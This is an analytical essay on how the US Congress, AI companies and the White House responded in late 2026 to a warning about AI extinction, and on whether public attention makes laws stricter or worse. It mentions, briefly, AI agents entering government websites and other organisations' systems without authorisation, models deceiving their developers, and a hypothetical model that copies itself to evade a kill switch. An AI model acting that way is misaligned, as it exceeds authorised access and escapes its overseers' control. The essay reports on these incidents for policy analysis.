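A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon's warning was wrong and that people who made such predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would save staff from having to learn about AI themselves. One anonymous member's comments are weak evidence of how common this reaction was, but they show that a lawmaker can reject a forecast of extinction and still agree that Congress should pay more attention to AI.

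Democrats also had a reason to wait. Many expected to win at least one chamber, and Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority for the next Congress. A party that expects to write a bill on its own terms in January has less reason to compromise in September, and it can blame its opponents for doing nothing in the meantime.

The shortage of time is the easiest of these explanations to test, because it became less important after the election. Congress returned in November but had not passed a frontier AI law by 4 December. A few weeks is not long, but the delay suggests that the leaders' opposition and the disputes over the text were larger obstacles.

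### What the companies promised

AI companies responded faster than Congress did. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from inside the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators this access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not make the same promise.

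OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September. Three days later, it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The pause coincided with news that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites, so that incident probably explains the timing of the pause better than Coxon's warning does.

Four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued over the promises, accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. The problem behind the employees' letter in July was that companies are afraid to slow down alone. Whatever the lawsuit's merits, they may now also end up in court if they coordinate. Congress could remove this risk by legalizing such agreements.

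On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They committed their companies to:

- internal controls on frontier models;
- dedicated oversight teams;
- independent external auditors;
- an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

The accord was voluntary, and on the same day *The New York Times* published an article that gave reason to doubt such promises. According to a summary of the article by Lau and colleagues, staff had warned that OpenAI supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

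Trump signed the accord 15 days after he called the danger a hoax. The warning probably contributed to this change. Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. This was a week after Coxon's post and ten days before the news about government websites, so that news cannot have prompted the meeting, though it may have affected what the companies agreed to. Earlier incidents could also have prompted the meeting, and the companies may have preferred an accord to a law.

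The accord may have relieved some of the pressure on Congress, as Trump's executive order on family separation may have done in 2018. But it did not cause the standstill in the Senate, which Everett and Gold reported early that morning, hours before the leaders met reporters at the White House. Senators may have known an accord was coming, though, and decided to wait for it.

### From the election to December

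Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Sanders says AI was a major campaign issue nationwide. Far more voters named the cost of living than AI as important to their vote, so the result is poor evidence that they wanted an AI law. The change of control does affect who chairs the committees and schedules votes, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them.

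By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised her FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Her July version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The new version drops that provision. Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version with her, has not formally joined the new one, but Trahan says they are still talking.

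The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI development. Of the three proposals, this act comes closest to addressing the subject of Coxon's warning.

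SAFE AI is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It is still a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, and Amodei and Coxon were worried about what models might do sooner than that.

Hashim and colleagues, who welcome the proposals, argue that members of Congress have moved from vague statements to bill text that addresses the actual risks. This is a real change from September, when members were mostly promoting older bills or calling for unspecified action. But bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. For now, the proposals mainly serve to show colleagues, companies and voters what the sponsors will ask for next year. Members have also formed a bipartisan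 AI caucus, an informal group that can develop proposals but cannot hold votes on them.

In early December, Congress was occupied with hearings on the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Committees questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said he had not known of any diversion. A count of AI-related hearings would include these, although the export scandal is a much more likely cause of them than the warnings about extinction.

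The administration has gone further than Congress. It already reviews advanced models before release, according to Hashim and colleagues, and MONITOR would in effect write this practice into law. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Without a statute, Trump or a later president could end these arrangements as quickly as Trump ended Biden's executive order.

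### Whether lobbying had prepared Congress

Another explanation for the response in September is that years of private lobbying had prepared lawmakers, and Coxon only gave them an occasion to speak. ControlAI (2026), a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, reported in March that it had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices. It also says on its page about its American work that it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

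Congress has 535 voting members, so 90 offices would be about one in six. That is enough to matter, but the numbers are ControlAI's own, and a briefing may not persuade anyone. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to what ControlAI wants, while the bills with more bipartisan support propose testing, disclosure or a kill switch. Other lobbyists were struggling. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, appealed publicly for money and warned that the group, which lobbied Congress directly for strong safety laws, would otherwise close within 30 days.

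Lawmakers had discussed the danger before September. Representative Min's office describes an earlier roundtable at which members of a House Oversight subcommittee shared their fears about AI with executives and academics, while most of Congress was occupied with surveillance, Iran and homeland security. The roundtable got little attention, but it shows that some members took an interest without being prompted by a viral post.

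Advances in AI may have done as much as lobbying to prepare Congress. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. The shift was clearest among Trump's officials, who had previously dismissed such risks. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, likewise links early September's proposals to recent cyber incidents and fears of losing control of models.

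Dozens of members spoke up in the same three days, and the obvious change that week was the warning and the coverage it received, along with Anthropic's latest disclosure. Lobbying and Mythos had both been influences for months, so neither explains the timing. Lobbying better explains what members had ready to propose. Under Kingdon's theory, we would expect this combination, because specialists prepare solutions over years and a sudden event gets lawmakers to consider them.

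ControlAI could help test the lobbying explanation by comparing its list of briefed offices with the members who called for action between 8 and 11 September. If briefed members were no more likely to do so than others in their party, the briefings probably did little to prepare them. A higher rate among briefed members would be harder to interpret, because the offices that accepted a briefing may already have been worried about AI.

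## Whether attention makes laws stricter or worse

The three frontier AI proposals in Congress in December 2026 vary widely in strictness, from the revised FRONTIER Act to SAFE AI, but strictness alone doesn't show which would be the better law.

A law's strictness is how much it forbids or requires and how heavily it punishes violations. Its quality depends on whether it fits the problem, officials can enforce it, it is worth its cost and it lasts. Both strict and weak laws can be good or bad.

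| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | US rule of 1985 that cut lead in petrol by about 90% | British rule of 1991 that made courts order the killing of harmless dogs of banned types |
| Weak | US Toxics Release Inventory of 1986, which makes factories publish what they release | Dutch voluntary code of 1997 on how to run companies |

The American government estimated that the petrol rule's benefits far exceeded its cost. The Toxics Release Inventory sets no limits on pollution, but reported releases fell by more than 40% over about a decade, partly because factories changed how they counted them.

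Media attention could make an AI law both stricter and worse. Advocates mostly hope for a stricter law, while critics mostly fear a worse one.

### How business wins when few people are watching

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. The four countries adopted different rules, but in each country the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition. Differences between governing parties did not explain the results.

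Takeover law is technical and few voters follow it, so politicians gain little by mastering it. Legislators and reporters defer to managers, who already understand it, and governments invite managers onto the committees that write the rules. Culpepper thinks these advantages give managers more influence than campaign donations do.

The Dutch code of 1997 is an example. A former chief executive chaired the committee that wrote it. Companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but trade unions did not. Dutch companies essentially ignored the committee's 40 recommendations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, quotes Culpepper as explaining that the managers still got what they wanted most, because the committee left their takeover defences alone.

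Managers lose much of this advantage when many voters start to care. Reporters then have a reason to learn the technical details, and politicians can win votes by opposing business. Culpepper's examples are executive pay and the conflicts of interest at accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed.

Frontier AI is as technical as takeover law but gets far more coverage. The theory implies that AI companies will have the most influence over details that newspapers don't cover, such as what counts as an adequate safety test. Officials often settle such details after a law passes, when attention has faded, so a strict statute could still lead to weak rules.

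Companies don't always lose when the public is watching, as the veto of California's SB 1047 showed. Culpepper's comparison also cannot fully separate attention from its causes, because the scandal that made voters notice accounting firms also showed legislators that the old rules had failed. The studies of House votes after natural disasters are better evidence on this point, because a hurricane distracts voters without revealing anything about an unrelated bill. Members still voted more closely with their donors after disasters.

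### Whether attention brings laws closer to public opinion

If attention weakens business influence, laws on prominent issues should be closer to what most voters want. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested this in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). They estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, health care and policing, and checked whether the state had adopted each one. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues.

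*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven health and immigration policies, found that the match between state policy and public opinion had improved somewhat. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. Independent safety standards for AI companies have such a majority, with support from 86% of Americans.

Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 laws in nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a law. This let him compare 4,094 votes by legislators with majority opinion in their districts, and he found that the two agreed 66% of the time. This figure is higher than Lax and Phillips's, but the two are compatible because Matsusaka measured how individual legislators voted, and a state's policy can differ from what most of its legislators' districts want. The laws he studied were also not typical,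 because somebody had cared enough to challenge them.

None of this directly measures the strictness or quality of laws. Attention that brings a law closer to public opinion makes it stricter only if the majority wants a stricter law, and it can make the law worse if the majority wants one that doesn't work.

*Policy responsiveness and media attention* (Chen, 2023) came closer to tracing the content of laws back to the news. Chen studied fracking, a method of extracting gas by injecting fluid into rock, in 15 American states from 2007 to 2017. She used a computer model to identify the main topics in 8,903 news reports, then checked whether 169 pieces of legislation addressed the topics that had been prominent before each piece was introduced.

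In Democratic-leaning states, legislators consistently took up topics from the news. When unemployment was high, they were likely to pay more attention to creating jobs than to regulating fracking. Bills by Democrats followed the news of the previous six months more closely than bills by Republicans did, but the sponsor's party made no difference for older news.

A bill can address a topic in the news by loosening the rules, so Chen's measure doesn't show that coverage made the laws stricter. Reporters and legislators may also have been reacting to the same spills and protests. Her results do suggest that the same stories about AI could lead to different bills depending on who is in power and how the economy is doing.

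### How fear can outrun the evidence

The best-known theory of how attention produces bad laws comes from Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, this habit and social pressure reinforce each other:

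1. A striking event or claim makes a danger easy to recall, and some people express alarm.
2. Others who know little about the subject take that alarm as evidence and become alarmed too.
3. People who have doubts keep quiet, because they don't want to seem callous.
4. The public hears more alarm and less doubt, so the danger seems better established and more people join in.
5. Politicians face a demand for costly action that they can't safely refuse.

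Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal there, covered it with soil and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. Builders put up more than 200 houses. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years. Local newspapers then began to report that residents feared for their health.

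In August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency at Love Canal and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Other residents, led by Lois Gibbs, asked why their health mattered less. Within weeks Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Tests had found only low levels of carcinogens, and some scientists soon said people were exaggerating the danger. But anyone who publicly questioned alarming new health data risked fierce criticism.

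In May 1980 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it as flawed. Residents held two federal officials hostage that month, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, at a cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

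Later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein think the government would have saved far more lives by spending the money on reducing other risks, since smoking, poor diet and lack of exercise were killing about 700,000 Americans a year.

But the Environmental Protection Agency had been working on a waste law before the story became national news, so the cascade may have affected the law's timing and size more than whether it passed. The case against Superfund has also weakened since 1999. In 2011 the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that babies whose mothers lived near a Superfund site before its clean-up had a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects. The law helped people elsewhere, even though Love Canal may have been a poor reason to pass it.

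Cascades can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they accept that such campaigns often force debate on long-ignored problems. They propose protecting officials from sudden public pressure with scientific review, cost–benefit analysis and a public database of risks.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement addressed the silence of people who feared extinction but would not say so. By September 2026 Democrats may have felt the opposite pressure, to hide their doubts, since the senior Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon's warning was wrong said so only anonymously. A full national cascade seems unlikely, though, while the president can call the danger a hoax and a well-funded industry can pay people to argue against strict laws. Smaller cascades could still occur within a party or a community of researchers.

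### When a response counts as an overreaction

*Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines policy overreaction by perceived as well as objective costs and benefits, so people can agree about what a law does but disagree about whether it is an overreaction.

In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2021) argues that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. Governor Carey fits this description, though he may also have believed that the families were in danger.

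Voters may reward an overreaction because they respond more to how frightening a danger is than to how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a vivid account of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think governments neglect probabilities in the same way.

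This matters for AI because the value of a law may depend mainly on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a rule costs $5 billion a year and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.5% a year without the rule, since 0.5% × ½ × $2 trillion = $5 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should therefore support the rule, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should consider it an overreaction. AI experts' estimates differ by much more than this factor of ten.

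### Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is the usual British example of a law that Parliament passed in a panic. It followed a series of dog attacks and a press campaign for government action. The Act banned pit bull terriers and three other types of dog, and made it a crime for the owner of any dog to let it get dangerously out of control in public.

*Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) quotes the High Court, which in 2008 called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute". At first, courts had to order the destruction of banned dogs even if they were harmless. Parliament changed this in 1997, but Spark (2023), in *Striking the balance*, thinks the Act still has the basic flaw of assuming that the dogs themselves are the problem. Harding (2022), in *Responses to the issue of status dogs*, cites research that described police enforcement as "patchy".

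Baldwin, Hood and Rothstein (2000), in *Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act*, tested the law with a government task force's method for judging regulation. According to Spark, Hood concluded that the law was not the universal failure that people often describe. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association published a similar defence, *Muzzling the menace* (2012), which calls the Act's reputation as knee-jerk legislation a caricature and points out that it also toughened the law for owners of every breed. The ban and the general duty on owners are separate provisions, and one can be better than the other.

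The evidence on whether the ban made people safer is poor. *Dangerous Dogs Act*, on the anti-ban campaign site Deed Not Breed, quotes the chairman of a parliamentary committee, who said that the ban had not stopped a rise in deaths and injuries. But attacks might have risen faster without it. MRCVSonline's *MPs call for review of 'misguided' dog control laws* reports that in 2018 the committee called the law "well intentioned but misguided" and asked for an independent review of whether banned breeds were more dangerous than others, which was still unsettled 27 years after the ban began.

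Press campaigns have had similar effects elsewhere. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, compared several Western European countries and found that, in the right political conditions, a single dog bite could force politicians to act, and that each country's institutions affected what its politicians did next. An outcry may therefore determine when a government acts, while institutions have more influence over what it does.

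Britain used the Dangerous Dogs Act again despite its reputation. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak announced a ban on another type of dog, the XL Bully, which took effect that December. In *Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*, Weir calls both the original law and the new ban reactive. About six weeks after announcing the ban, Sunak declined to rush into regulating AI, whose developers had far more political power than dog owners.

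### The Sarbanes–Oxley Act

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is a harder case, because Congress made it strict against the wishes of a powerful industry. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the following April the House passed a fairly mild bill on corporate accounting. In June the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding billions of dollars in expenses. A month later Congress passed a law much closer to the Senate's stricter bill, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

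The Act set up a board to oversee auditors, who had largely regulated themselves. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited, and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and companies to check their own financial controls. The scandal made the law stricter within weeks, which is good evidence for Culpepper's theory.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by Yale law professor Roberta Romano, reviewed existing research on four of the Act's main requirements and concluded that they were unlikely to help. Most studies, for example, had found no link between auditors' consulting work and bad audits. Romano argued that Congress had adopted ideas already circulating in Washington, and that members facing an election in a few months had no time to ask whether those ideas would have prevented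 the scandals. She later proposed that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them.

John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, defended the Act in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He thought its most important achievement was the new board that inspects auditors and can punish them, which was not one of the four requirements Romano concentrated on. He accepted that the early costs were high. One survey of large companies put the average first-year cost of the rules on financial controls at more than $4 million. But he expected costs to fall as companies gained experience, and the benefits, such as investors' trust in company accounts, to be real but hard to measure.

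In 2014 Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. They found that its costs had fallen. Those costs had hit small companies hardest, and Congress had exempted many of them from the most expensive requirement. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the studies could not show that the Act was the reason. Coates and Srinivasan, one of whom had defended the law, concluded that nobody could say whether it had done more good than harm.

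The Act has been enforceable and has lasted, but its value remains uncertain after a decade of research, even though it regulated thousands of companies that publish audited accounts every year. An AI law would apply to perhaps a dozen developers and aim to prevent an event that may never happen, so researchers would have much less data to assess its value.

### Why famous failures mislead

Critics who argue that attention produces bad laws usually cite laws that are famous for being bad. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws amid heavy coverage and 100 that hardly anyone notices, and 20 of each turn out badly. Reporters keep following the prominent laws, so the public hears about 15 failures among them and only 2 among the obscure ones. Anyone who counted only the publicized failures would conclude that coverage makes failure more than seven times as likely, although both groups fail at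 the same rate.

Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they chose cases that illustrate their theory well, and they joke that such vivid stories exploit their readers' own availability heuristic. The cases show that cascades can lead to bad laws, but not how often they do.

Quiet laws can be very costly too. In December 2000 Congress attached a long bill to a spending package, with little public attention. The bill exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis called this a key turning point on the way to the crash, although its Republican members dissented from the report. If Culpepper is right, many other quiet laws favour the companies they regulate, but few become notorious.

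Critics also tend to leave out the harm caused by acting too late. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that people who ignore probabilities can also treat a real risk as nonexistent. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999, and diseases caused by asbestos still kill about 5,000 people there each year. Lists of bad laws omit these deaths because no single statute is to blame for them.

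In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. They judged only four to be false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists still disagreed about it. The agency favours precaution, and a different team might have classified some of the doubtful cases differently. A rule against a real danger can also cost too much, so the low number of false alarms does not show that all the other responses were good.

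A fairer test would start with a random sample of laws. One team could measure how much coverage each law received before it passed, and another, without seeing those figures, could score the law's quality ten years later. Researchers would also need to compare laws on problems of similar difficulty, because legislators may take up harder problems when the public is watching.

### The "technopanic" argument

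In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the case against alarm to AI. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue reasonably. They object to "fear appeals and threat inflation", which they think crowd out careful discussion and can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that prevent useful innovation. Barkley works for the Abundance Institute, an American group that promotes new technology.

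They describe a competition among news outlets for the most frightening headline, which peaked in June 2023 when *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike, and the journalist Michael Cuenco, who called for an indefinite ban on AI. They object that people who make such extreme proposals tend to ignore the costs.

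This objection is reasonable, because a legislator can't judge a ban without knowing its drawbacks. The claim that existential risk gets most of the attention is weaker, since Allaham and colleagues found it in under 3% of articles about AI. A magazine cover may influence politicians more than hundreds of ordinary articles, but that is a claim about influence rather than the amount of coverage.

Strict laws have not followed the alarm as closely as the argument suggests. No government has adopted anything like Yudkowsky's or Cuenco's proposals. The strictest American state bills failed or became milder, and the EU's AI Act was proposed before the headlines. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors could reply that strict bills failed because people like them fought back. That may be partly true, and they argue only that alarm can lead to strict rules. But they still have few examples of bad laws that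 alarm has produced.

Calling the reaction a "panic" also assumes that it is out of proportion to the risk. Even a modest rule may be an overreaction if the risk of extinction is tiny, but a rule that delays useful products could easily be worth it if the risk is 10%. The listed signs of panic, such as talk of apocalypse and calls for sweeping intervention, would appear whether the warning was true or false.

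In her Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt adds that campaigners have since shifted from talking about extinction to talking about national security and "dual-use" technology, and that this has allowed their earlier proposals to return. If she is right, a law might end up better suited to the danger its supporters talked about than to the one they had in mind.

Supporters of the warnings can reply that without urgency there might be no law at all. According to Prospect, *Billionaire Backlash*, a 2026 book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee, argues that corporate scandals are one of the few things that can break companies' hold on regulation. They developed the idea while studying the American banking reforms of 2010, when even the worst financial crisis in decades had not been enough to secure a strong law. In their account, scandals turn mild public support into anger, and legislators become too embarrassed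 to block a bill for their allies in business. But Grossmann points out in an interview with them, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that this often fails, especially in the United States.

American drug law shows both the benefit and the danger of urgency. By the summer of 1962 a Senate bill to regulate drug companies had lost many of its strictest provisions. In July *The Washington Post* reported that a government scientist, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and since then companies have had to prove that a drug works before they can sell it.

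Most people now take the requirement to prove that a drug works for granted. It went well beyond the problem in the news, because thalidomide was dangerous rather than ineffective. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though others have disputed how much of the fall it caused. Advocates had prepared the bill for other reasons, and it was ready when the scandal broke, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

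An AI incident could speed the passage of whichever bill is ready. If a model disabled a hospital network next spring, Congress might pass a law requiring kill switches within weeks, even if nobody had shown that a kill switch would work on a model that had copied itself elsewhere. Haste may harm a law more than attention does. Legislators can reduce that harm by testing and revising proposals before an incident, and advocates can use quiet periods to look for weaknesses in those proposals.

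### Which AI provisions can be judged yet

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to assess their quality, but some of their provisions are beginning to produce evidence.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What observers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | It did not last |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Whether developers publish what they must |
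| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether developers have published safety plans |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only the text |

The duty to publish a safety plan is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the plan is on a company's website. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the company follows its plan. Nobody yet knows whether any of these laws has reduced the risk of extinction, and it will never be possible to find out from extinction statistics.

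Incident reports may be the first useful evidence about whether SB 53 fits the problem. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that clearly increase catastrophic risk. Some of the incidents that alarmed Congress in September 2026, in which models reached other organisations' systems without hurting anyone, may therefore fall outside the law's definition.

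California must publish anonymised summaries of these reports each year from January 2027. If the first summary contains very few incidents, researchers could compare it with what companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026. A large gap would suggest that the definition is too narrow or that companies are underreporting, and the state could correct either problem without waiting for another public alarm.
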